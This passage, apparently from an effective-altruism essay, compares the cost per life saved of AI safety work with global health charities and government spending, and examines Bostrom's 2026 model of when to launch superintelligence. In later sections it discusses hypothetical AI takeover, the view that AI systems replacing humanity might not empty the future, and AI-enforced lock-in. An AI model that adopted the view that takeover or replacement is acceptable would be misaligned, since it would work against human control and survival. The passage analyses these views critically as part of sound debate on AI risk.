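| Animal welfare | Ten times as effective as global health | $450 (in human equivalents) |
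| Engineered pandemics | About a hundred times cheaper to reduce than a cautious published estimate | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk | $1,250 |
| Global health | GiveWell's estimate | $4,500 |

The AI figure comes from an old estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce the risk from AI by 1%. Lifland read this as 1% of the existing risk and assumed 30 years of spending, or $3 billion. Ord puts the risk this century at 10%, so the spending would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. That saves an expected eight million of the eight billion people alive today, at $375 each.

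The top line of the table is weak evidence of actual costs, because it gives the price that a fund hoped to pay. One reader objected that GiveWell could announce a goal of saving lives for $500 each without proving that anyone could do it. The person who proposed the target wrote that much of it came from an afternoon of relatively clear thinking. Some of the projects he had in mind would help survivors rebuild, so they would save few of the people alive now.

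For pandemics, Lifland started from an estimate that $250 billion would remove 1% of the risk. With Ord's estimate of a 3% risk this century, that comes to about $104,000 per life saved. Lifland divided this cost by about a hundred because he thought the $250 billion estimate was too cautious and because work against the worst pandemics would also prevent smaller ones.

He knew of no estimate of how much spending could reduce nuclear risk, so he assumed that $25 billion would remove 1% of a 40% chance of a war that killed five billion people. He described this as the same rate as for pandemics, but the pandemic estimate was $250 billion, which would make the cost $12,500 per life saved.

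The animal welfare figure depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a human death. One commenter thought that campaigns to improve conditions on chicken farms did 10,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities. Someone who counted only creatures alive today would value these campaigns at almost nothing. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, so most of the hens that benefit from a ban on cages have not hatched when the campaign begins.

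Lifland concluded that the costs are all within a factor of ten or a hundred of one another, and that the estimates are too rough to rank them with confidence. If so, someone who thinks AI safety is far more important than global health probably either cares about future people or has a much higher estimate of the risk.

### Where the estimates disagree

On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that would save an expected 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today, at $12,500 each. That is nearly three times the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities. When Greaves and MacAskill count 100 trillion future people, the cost is $1 each.

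Greaves and MacAskill's cost per present life is about 33 times Lifland's, and the difference in assumed risk more than accounts for the gap. Both calculations assume that the money removes 1% of the risk, and Greaves and MacAskill assume this takes $1 billion, compared with Lifland's $3 billion. But Lifland starts from a 10% risk and they start from 0.1%. With a 10% risk, their cost falls to $125 per life. Two people who care only about those alive today could therefore disagree completely about AI safety because one thinks the risk is a hundred times greater.

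Counting only present people makes an even bigger difference for other dangers. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that the asteroid survey reduced extinction risk by about 5 × 10^−16 for each $100. That comes to $25 million per present life saved. For pandemics, they use an extinction risk of about 1 in 22,000 this century, far below Ord's figure, and assume that $250 billion would remove 1% of it. That comes to almost $70 million per present life saved. Both calculations leave out disasters that would kill millions without ending humanity, and preventing those may be the main reason to do this work if only present people count.

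### The calculation in 2026

Charities still save lives at about the price Lifland used. GiveWell estimates an average cost per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage childhood vaccination and $5,500 for bednets, based on the money it directed from 2022 to 2024. GiveWell (2026) reports that it directed $427 million in its 2025 accounting year and expects this to save 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life. That figure is a little too high because GiveWell counted lives only for grants aimed mainly at reducing deaths. In 2026 GiveWell made its largest grant ever, $276 million for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it expects to avert about 67,000 deaths at roughly $4,100 each.

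The number of people at risk has not changed much either. About 7.5 billion of the 8.3 billion people alive now will still be living in the late 2030s. With that number, the cost of saving the life of one person alive today is about $400 on Lifland's assumptions about AI and $13,300 on Greaves and MacAskill's.

Commenters pointed out in 2022 that Lifland's figures assumed all eight billion people alive today would live through the century. They have about 45 years left on average, so if the danger were spread evenly over a hundred years, only about 45% of them would be alive when it struck, and Lifland's $375 would become about $830. The correction is small, however, because AI may come soon, while most of them are still alive.

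An AI catastrophe in 2036 would take about 38 years of life from the average person alive today, while a three-year-old saved from malaria might gain 67. Compared with malaria charities, AI safety is therefore a little over half as good when measured in years of life saved as when measured in deaths prevented.

But many of the children whom bednets save are not "present people" in the strict sense. The Congolese nets will go out from 2027 to 2029, and children under five account for about 70% of malaria deaths worldwide. A two-year-old who survives in 2029 because of one of those nets was not alive when GiveWell made the grant. A donor who counted only people alive today would have to ignore her, and few donors would. This may mean that most donors care about everyone alive in the near term, including people not yet born.

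### What another dollar does

Total spending on AI safety has changed much more than these other numbers. Benjamin Todd replied to Lifland that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was probably very cost-effective, but the world would probably spend at least tens of billions over the following decades. A donor can add only to the end of that spending, where Todd guessed a dollar does 10 to 100 times less good than in the first billion. Applying his guess to Lifland's $375 per life gives $3,750 to $37,500. Todd thought a donor who cared only about the near term might well prefer bednets.

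Lifland thought this plausible but not obvious for AI. In a young field nobody knows which problems are easy, and some earlier work may have done no good. Todd's best guess was logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. We can use this rule to estimate how the cost rises as the field grows. Suppose the world spent $50 million a year on AI safety when 80,000 Hours made its estimate. That is the top of Ord's range for 2020, and Shulman and Thornley still put the total at less than $100 million. Each row below shows the cost of adding another $100 million a year for 30 years.

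| Existing spending per year | Cost per present life at 10% risk | At 5% risk | At 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $400 | $800 | $4,000 |
| $300 million | $1,500 | $3,100 | $15,000 |
| $1 billion | $4,600 | $9,200 | $46,000 |
| $5 billion | $22,000 | $44,000 | $220,000 |

At a 10% risk, AI safety stops being cheaper than the charities once the world spends about $1 billion a year on it. At a 1% risk, it is only slightly cheaper even at the start. Spending in 2026 is uncertain, but it must be well above the 2020 range. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years might reasonably divide these costs by three, since only ten of the 30 years of spending would come before it arrived. This assumes that a third of the money would still remove the same share of the risk.

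In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill wrote that short-term and long-term concerns might justify the same work for now. But he called this overlap fragile and said it could end as more money went into reducing existential risk.

Saving each additional life through charity also costs more as funding grows. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Otis Reid (2026) writes that the funder Coefficient Giving and its partner will give GiveWell's recommendations $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028. Reid accepts that this lowers the value of the next dollar, but he expects GiveWell to keep finding more good programmes than it can fund. There is room to grow, since more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, and GiveWell calculates that 87.5% of those deaths would not happen if the children faced the death rates of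 rich countries. For the next few years, the cost of saving a life through charity will probably rise more slowly than the cost of reducing AI risk.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2022), in *No, longtermism is not redundant*, doubts that the AI estimates are worth much. He finds it plausible that safety researchers and policy experts will together prevent extinction, but he had seen no convincing estimate that one more dollar or hour of alignment work does as much for present beings as one spent on GiveWell's charities or campaigns against factory farming. None of the numbers above would satisfy him, because they all rest on someone's judgement of what share of the risk a given sum would remove, while GiveWell can draw on many good trials of bed nets and malaria medicine.

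Safety research can still be the better choice despite doubt on this scale. If there is a 10% chance that the figure of $400 is right and a 90% chance that the money achieves nothing, the expected cost is $4,000 per life, still slightly less than the charities' cost. The charities would be the better choice only if the doubt were greater than that or included the possibility of harm. Safety research could, for example, make AI easier to sell and so bring dangerous systems sooner. A donor who thinks harm almost as likely as benefit should expect her donation to do very little good overall, however large the danger.

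### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley compare the cost with what governments already pay to save lives. Americans accept slightly riskier jobs for higher wages and pay for smoke alarms and airbags, and economists use such choices to calculate the value of a statistical life. For example, if people will each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them will together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

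Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one such catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of at most nine billion people. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

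Next they price a set of measures for the US government. These include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a system that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety and governance. They put the total below $400 billion over a decade and assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefits follow in a few steps:

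1. A 0.1-point cut in the risk lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 points, because at least five in nine people would die.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At the lowest value of $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything at once and the benefit comes only after ten years, a 7% annual discount reduces this to $646 billion.

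The benefit exceeds the cost by almost $250 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose low values. They think a 0.5-point reduction is more likely. With that reduction, the $11.8 million value and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is their own judgement. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. The calculation still works if the true figure is only 0.062 points, about a thirtieth of the decade's risk.

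The argument is weaker for AI safety than for the package as a whole. Of roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion would go to pandemics and only up to $10 billion to AI. The pandemic measures would be worth funding even if no pandemic ever got much worse than COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. No past AI disaster can justify the AI spending in the same way. But $10 billion is a small enough sum that, by the same method, it is worth spending if it cuts the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumption implies a cut of 0.01 percentage points for that money, more than six times as much.

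Alexander's warning that AI might kill "you and everyone you know" therefore gives people a better reason to vote for AI safety than to donate to it. On Lifland's assumptions, a $1,000 donation reduces the donor's chance of death by about one in three billion. If she values her life at $7 million, that reduction is worth less than a cent to her. Shulman and Thornley call this a collective action problem. Everyone gains from a safer world, but an individual who works for it bears most of the burden and gets almost none of the benefit.

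### Why they want future generations left out

Preventing a catastrophe is already very valuable for living people, but Shulman and Thornley think that counting future people as well would ruin the case for action by democratic governments. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots". If officials combined the restricted estimate of 100 trillion future lives with the government's value of $7 million per life, cutting extinction risk by one in a million would be worth $700 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists against mixing the two methods in this way.

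A government that took such sums seriously could pay scientists large salaries to leave risky fields. It could build underground colonies whose residents lived permanently cut off from everyone else and trained to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and sport, and voters would vote it out of office.

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would gain little from such a policy, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies funding the best ways of reducing existential risk. Measures can also overlap, so that adopting one reduces the benefit of another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and early detection could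 halve the second. The first measure adopted would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but the second would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

Shulman and Thornley make one exception for what they call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people alive today but improve humanity's distant prospects. The main example is refuges, well-stocked shelters from which a small group could rebuild after a disaster. Refuges would save few of today's people, so they fail a test based on present lives. But governments sometimes count what citizens will pay for moral reasons, as the US Justice Department did when it considered how much people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for refuges, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would pay for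 extensive ones. They want longtermists to persuade the public to care about such goods and to ask governments only for what the public will support.

Ord objected that longtermism doesn't have to demand excessive sacrifices. Someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may force its citizens to give up, just as people who value foreigners equally don't usually demand that their country give away most of its income. One can also think extinction is especially bad because it would break a chain of ten thousand generations, without multiplying the loss by trillions of possible future lives. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed raising spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of 1% of world output, with 1% as a possible long-term goal. He thought this was close to what Shulman and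 Thornley wanted.

The reply to Ord was that their $400 billion covered ten years, not one, and that the gentler kinds of longtermism do not determine how much risk reduction a government should demand for each $1 billion. Ord seems right that longtermists can accept limits. But the limits, rather than the number of future people, then determine the budget, and a finance ministry would still need some other way to set it.

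### Why a good buy for a government can be a bad buy for a donor

Shulman and Thornley's package would save about five million lives worldwide in expectation, because it cuts a risk to five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. At $400 billion, each life costs $80,000, almost 18 times GiveWell's cost per life saved. Even with their preferred 0.5-point reduction, each life costs $16,000. A donor free to fund anything would buy bednets, as long as the price of nets did not rise too much.

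The package is worth the money to the US government because Americans value their own safety highly. Saving each of the 181,500 American lives costs about $2.2 million, and the government values a life at $7 million or more. The same spending saves the other 4.8 million people at no extra cost. GiveWell's charities can save a child for $4,500 because the children's families and governments have too little money to do it themselves. Americans have already bought the cheap protection, so saving another American life costs much more.

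Under the government's test, spending is worthwhile if it costs less than about $129,000 for each life saved worldwide. Under the donor's test, the limit is about $4,500. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate for AI safety is $13,300 per life, which easily meets the government's test but fails the donor's. This is why Lifland thought Shulman's argument about government budgets couldn't settle what effective altruists should do with their own money and careers. Todd agreed, although he also thought the US government should spend more on existential risks just to protect its own citizens.

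A donor might do better by campaigning for the United States government to adopt the whole package. If $10 million of campaigning raised the chance of adoption by one percentage point, it would save 50,000 lives in expectation, at $200 each. This estimate leaves out the good that the government's $400 billion would otherwise have done, and the one percentage point is only an assumption. But that effect is easier to imagine than a $10 million research grant cutting extinction risk by about one in 150,000, which it would have to do to save as many people.

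Mathers, who defended Chappell, thinks society should spend something on the risk of human-level AI in the next ten years, and he does paid forecasting work on AI. But he isn't sure whether effective altruists should fund AI safety, and his own donations go to animal welfare.

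## Where present people and the far future call for different AI policies

Alignment research costs a government money, but delaying superintelligence may also delay the cures it could bring, and people alive today would die waiting for them. So someone who counts only those people and someone who counts every later generation can both support safety research but disagree about how much risk to accept. MacAskill predicted in 2022 that people who came to AI safety because of near-term stakes might end up wanting to speed AI up, and some writers now argue for doing so.

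### Surgery for a fatal condition

In February 2026, Bostrom published the most detailed calculation of this kind. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, roughly the gap between world life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, and people would then live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching now gives more expected years than never launching when

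(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is far more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The high threshold also depends on everyone getting the treatment. If one person in a hundred got the 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, the average would be about 54 years and the threshold about 25%.

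In Bostrom's next model, people can delay the launch to do more safety work. One person in 40 dies each year before the launch, and each year of safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining AI risk. Waiting makes sense as long as a year of safety work saves more people than die of other causes in that year. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. After eight months it is about 19%, and another year would remove about 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die in that year, and about four-fifths of them, or 2% of everyone, would have survived a launch, so from then on waiting loses more lives than it saves.

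The table gives the best delay for two starting risks, with and without a discount of 3% a year on future years of life.

| Yearly cut in AI risk | 20% risk, no discount | 20% risk, 3% discount | 50% risk, no discount | 50% risk, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
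| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Discounting lengthens the delays because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the two discounted delays in the 10% row fall to zero and 6.7 years. They rise to 1.1 and 8.4 years if people also value their first extra decade more than their hundredth.

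The assumption that 2.5% of people die each year has a large effect on the shorter delays. Bostrom puts actual deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is only 0.75% of 8.3 billion people. A constant 2.5% gives an average of 40 remaining years, but most people die old, so the model overstates deaths in the first years of waiting more than threefold. With actual death rates, which rise slowly as today's population ages, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year is about ten years instead of eight months, by which time the risk would be about 7%.

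The best launch date also depends on age. With the same risk and the same safety progress, an 80-year-old with a 6% annual chance of dying would live longest, on average, by accepting any risk below about 36%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so she would do better to wait more than twenty years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date earlier.

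His more elaborate models distinguish the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause afterwards. Once developers have the real system to test, he expects safety to improve very fast for some weeks or months and then more slowly. A short pause at that point would improve safety more than an equally long delay earlier, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

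Bostrom warns that none of this implies a particular policy. He left the analysis of future generations to later work, which he says may never get done. Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and attempts to delay it could backfire. A pause might come too early, move development into military programmes or less cooperative states, or become a permanent ban. But a breakthrough against ageing that did not need AGI would make much longer delays worthwhile, because people could wait for safer AI without dying first.

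### What people want for others

Critics object that the model leaves out most of what living people care about. Häggström doubts that many people would accept a 95% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a chance to live to 1,000, and thinks most would find even a 1% risk absurd. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

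Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, commented that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that although concern for children is a reason to wait, concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry. He agreed that people may want the world not to end, but said this belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

Even slight concern for later generations makes the best delay much longer. One commenter reran the simple model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. These people would expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

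Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. This holds for any chance above a few percent. If people in the year 1300 could expect another 28 years, a 3% chance of 1,400 years would have given them an expected 42, so by this reasoning they should have accepted a 97% chance of ending human history. Bostrom answered that governments care far more about their present citizens than about people who might live in future millennia. Habryka agreed that governments do not care about the two equally, but thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

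Evidence about public opinion is mixed. Another commenter cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest way, but more did when asked to consider the long-term consequences.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", an argument that makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under criticism. If anyone attacks the conclusion, Bostrom can say he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom said in the discussion that he would not defend this view as correct, and that it might be one part of a more plausible position. But he writes in his conclusion, without qualification, that surgery is the "appropriate analogy", and Habryka pointed out that this holds only for someone who already accepts the view. Surgery endangers the patient, but a failed launch would also prevent every later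 generation from existing.

### What a year of delay must achieve

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, where he counted everyone who might ever live. As Barnett summarises the argument, faster technology might save billions of lives, but extinction would prevent far more than 10^23 future lives, so even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth more than speed. Bostrom calculated that a cut of one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

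The two papers are consistent. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people would have to weigh those people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe, and he does this in his 2026 paper.

The two approaches differ in how much a one-year delay must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. Suppose superintelligence would end the 62 million deaths that now happen each year. A one-year delay would then mean 62 million more deaths, about 0.75% of everyone alive. If only present people count, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. If we also count 10^14 future lives, Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, a reduction of less than one in a million is enough.

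Cures might take years to arrive even with superintelligence, but this doesn't change the comparison much, because a year's delay would also push the cures back by a year. If the cures did less, the delay wouldn't need to lower extinction risk by as much. For example, if AI gave each dying person another 15 years, and extinction would take 45 years from the average person alive today, a one-year delay would need to lower the risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

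Barnett, who wants AI to move faster, accepts this kind of trade. He thinks a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay would not be for one point. The table below supports him in both cases if only present people count. He estimates that a ten-year delay would mean nearly a billion deaths, somewhat more than today's death rate implies.

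| Delay and cut in extinction risk | Present lives lost by waiting | Present lives saved | Future lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year for ten points | 62 million | 830 million | 10 trillion |
| Ten years for one point | 620 million | 83 million | 1 trillion |

The last column, which strongly favors both delays, leaves out the other existential risks people would face during them. Ord puts these at about 7% over the next century, or 0.07% a year, in addition to the 10% he gives to AI. If superintelligence would remove these dangers, ten years without it would add about 0.7 points of other risk, so the ten-year delay would lower the total risk by only about 0.3 points. That is still worth 300 billion future lives, but if the other risks were 50% higher, the delay would make extinction slightly more likely.

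*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) models this trade-off between the danger of deploying superintelligence and the protection it would give. For someone who cares only about survival, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the AI risk by no more than other dangers would add that year. We can apply this rule to the earlier example, where the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

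| What waiting costs | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of present people die each year, as Bostrom assumes | 8 months | 19% |
| Present people die at actual rates | About 10 years | 7% |
| A 0.07% chance each year of some other extinction | About 32 years | 0.7% |

The 32-year figure depends on safety research improving at the same rate for three decades. If progress slowed sharply after the first few years, as Bostrom expects, much of the wait would bring little benefit.

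A pause could also do lasting harm. If it had a 1% chance of becoming a permanent ban, and a future without advanced AI were half as valuable as one with it, the pause would have to cut extinction risk by about half a percentage point to compensate. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) finds that faster technological progress in general can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, partly because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. It finds exceptions when policy fails badly enough or when acceleration itself adds to the danger, and many people think AI is such an exception.

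Barnett disagrees with people who want a pause mostly about how much it would improve safety. He thinks AI has a very low chance of directly causing extinction, and that a delay would barely lower that chance. Planes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the problems and fixed them, and he thinks AI is improving in the same way. This is a good argument about ordinary failures, but it is weaker for a failure that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to learn from it. One critic noted that people adapt to new technology more easily when it arrives gradually, which is a reason to let society gain experience but not a reason to speed up.

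### Whether a takeover would empty the future

Barnett also denies that the 10^14 future lives belong in the calculation. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation and might settle the stars. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but other minds would fill the future, so the argument of *Astronomical Waste* would no longer apply. On this view, we should weigh the lives AI might end against the lives it might save.

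One reply is that the AI systems might not be conscious, so a universe full of them would contain nobody who could enjoy it. Barnett thinks this wrongly assumes that only biological brains can produce minds that matter. He adds that even if that assumption were true, people who want a delay would still have to show that the delay would permanently change the distant future. If AI eventually takes over, the delay only gives humans a little more time in charge.

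David Denkenberger, who studies global catastrophes, answered that the two futures would have to be almost exactly equal in value for the far future not to matter. If the future held 100 trillion lives, even a 1% difference in value between an AI civilisation and a human one would be worth a trillion lives. If there were a 99% chance that humans would lose control later anyway, preventing a takeover now would still be worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. Denkenberger's argument is stronger here, because Barnett would need to be nearly certain that human control could not last.

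However, the difference could go either way. As MacAskill points out, people who cannot tell which civilisation would be better have no far-future reason to prevent a takeover. Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, suspected an AI that killed everyone would use the universe poorly by his standards, and said he would still prefer future beings not to suffer after his death. Dylan Richardson thought AI systems' minds might be too strange or fleeting for them to build a civilisation.

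Barnett's argument also applies to only some AI disasters. Toby Tremlett, who works on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that people could use AI to make biological weapons before AI systems could keep running without humans. If such a weapon killed everyone, the power stations would eventually fail and the AI systems would stop too, leaving the future as empty as if an asteroid had killed everyone.

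Other objections concern lock-in. If the first powerful AI systems settle who holds power and what values they enforce, as MacAskill expects, a delay that changed who controlled them could have lasting effects. Barnett regards claims about permanent effects as extraordinary and thinks people would reject them in housing or healthcare policy. But AI could make possible an army that never dies or deserts, which housing policy cannot do. The disagreement is about whether AI would make lock-in possible, and people who think it unlikely have much less reason to accept a long delay for the sake of the far future.

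### When present people live past the hundred-year line

Hardly anyone alive today can expect to live another hundred years, but that would change on Bostrom's assumptions. If someone had a life expectancy of another 1,400 years, with the same small risk of death each year, about 93% of those expected years would come after the first hundred years and 49% after the first thousand.

This leads to an odd result for strong longtermism. Suppose a launch in 2026 had a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. Each person alive could expect 700 more years, about 650 of them after 2126. Nearly all the benefit would fall in the far future, so the launch would pass a longtermist test based only on when benefits occur. Yet someone who counted only people now alive could choose it for their sake, despite the 50% chance of human extinction.

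Bednets would also become far-future projects, so they would no longer work as Greaves and MacAskill's near-term benchmark. If a net saves a child in 2027 and she has even a 10% chance of receiving the treatment, that chance alone adds an expected 140 years to her life, about 130 of them after 2126. Moving the threshold to a thousand years would not fully restore the benchmark, since nearly half of a 1,400-year life expectancy lies beyond it.

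Most of this does not apply to anyone who discounts future years at 3%, because less than 5% of the discounted value of such a life would come after the first century. For everyone else, caring about the next thousand years may be a matter of self-interest. Unlike a longtermist's calculation, Bostrom's does not count people who do not yet exist.

### Collapse, conquest and survival

How much more AI matters than nuclear war also depends on whether one cares mainly about the far future or about people alive now. On Ord's estimates, AI is about a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, so it matters far more for the far future. But he thinks a full-scale nuclear war is half as likely as an existential catastrophe from AI. If such a war killed five billion people and an AI catastrophe killed everyone, AI would account for only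 about three times as many expected deaths among people now alive.

Someone who cares about present people therefore has more reason to worry about a collapse from which humanity could recover than someone focused on the far future. In reply to a comment, Bostrom said that a big nuclear war, a bad engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order could make a long wait bad for people alive today, even if humanity eventually recovered.

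The usual far-future argument is that a catastrophe that killed everyone would be vastly worse than one that killed 99%, because survivors could rebuild. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* summarises a challenge by Alexandrie and Eden, who accept that all lives count equally but dispute the argument's assumptions about population. The argument depends on the population growing back. If the 83 million survivors and their descendants only ever replaced themselves, the population would stay at that size, and the world would lose 99% of its future people as well as its present ones. Preventing a near-extinction would then be almost as important for the far future as preventing extinction.

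An AI takeover that spared people could benefit them and still be terrible for the far future. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model is the risk of death, and that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If it left people alive and gave them excellent medicine, they could gain from the launch, so he suggests that the highest tolerable chance of misalignment might be 100% on his assumptions. For a longtermist, permanently losing control to AI could still be one of the worst possible outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of an AI that keeps humans alive as we keep giant pandas, while the rest of the future is worth almost nothing.

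### How good a surviving future would be

Longtermists disagree among themselves about whether to concentrate on survival. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays of 2025 argue that improving futures in which humanity survives may matter at least as much. *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two aims by splitting the benefit of an action into two parts:

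benefit = change in chance of survival × value of surviving + new chance of survival × change in value of surviving

Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a surviving future would be half as good as the best possible one. Raising the chance of survival from 90% to 91% would add 0.5% of the best possible future's value in expectation. Raising the value of a surviving future from 50% to 51% of the best possible would add 0.9%.

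Following Maxipok can also lead to bad choices. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk that terrorists kill everyone with biological weapons, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the whole future 5% less valuable. The expected value is 99% of what a safe, free future would be worth without the government and 95% with it, but someone following Maxipok would choose the government.

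Maxipok would be a good rule if nearly every surviving future ended up either close to the best possible or close to worthless, because then only the chance of a good future would be worth changing. Bostrom thought civilisations that were good enough might converge on the best path over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that a permanent dictator could want almost anything, might never find out what was morally best, and might not care if he did.

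These considerations provide another reason for delay, unrelated to extinction. If a year of public debate before AGI made the long-term future 0.01% better, that would be worth ten billion lives out of 100 trillion, about 160 times the number of deaths the wait would cause. A person who counted only people now alive would reject the delay unless the debate also helped those people. She would also have little reason to care about another of the essay's proposals, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, unless she expected to live long enough to see people use those resources.

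### Outcomes worse than death

Bostrom's model gives life after a successful launch a positive value, so the worst outcome in it is death. Several commenters thought this left out the danger that worried them most. One argued that if powerful people aligned AI to themselves, they could hold everyone else in servitude with no escape, and that this becomes more likely as developers get better at making AI obedient. The commenters disagreed about how cruel such rulers would be, and one expected a prosperous but brainwashed population.

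A small chance of such an outcome can reverse the result. Suppose a launch had no risk of killing anyone and a 91% chance of giving people 1,400 ordinary years of life, but a 9% chance of giving them 1,400 years that were ten times as bad as ordinary life is good. Its expected value would be about 14 ordinary years, less than the 40 years people would have without it. The standard methods of preventing extinction might do nothing to reduce this danger, and making AI follow its owners' orders more reliably could increase it.

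People who think preventing suffering is more important than creating happiness can disagree with both Bostrom's 2026 paper and *Astronomical Waste*. They give less weight to extra centuries of pleasant life, so they think present people gain less from a quick launch. They also see less urgency in filling the universe with happy people, and may prefer an empty future to one with a great deal of misery. One commenter with this outlook opposed launching superintelligence in a world without good coordination or a good plan, even though he thought civilisation's prospects without it were poor. Within AI safety, someone like him may put preventing permanent cruelty, including cruelty to digital minds, ahead of preventing extinction.

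## Whether "longtermist" is a useful name for AI safety work

People can want safer AI for their own sake, for their children's, or for people living in the year 3000, and "longtermist" describes only the last of these reasons. Yet Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, used to keep its AI grants in a portfolio called "Longtermism". It renamed the portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" because, as it wrote in its *Glossary of Terms*, these risks "could threaten the lives of many people in the near future". It had already stopped calling its global health work "near-termist", a label that wrongly implied the work did not value future generations.

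Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, listed several similar changes, including a Longtermism Fund that became the Emerging Challenges Fund. He guessed that the organisations were worried about the word's public image. Other people dislike the word because they think it adds nothing to the case for AI safety, or that it gives the wrong idea of when the danger will come.

### Whether the word adds anything

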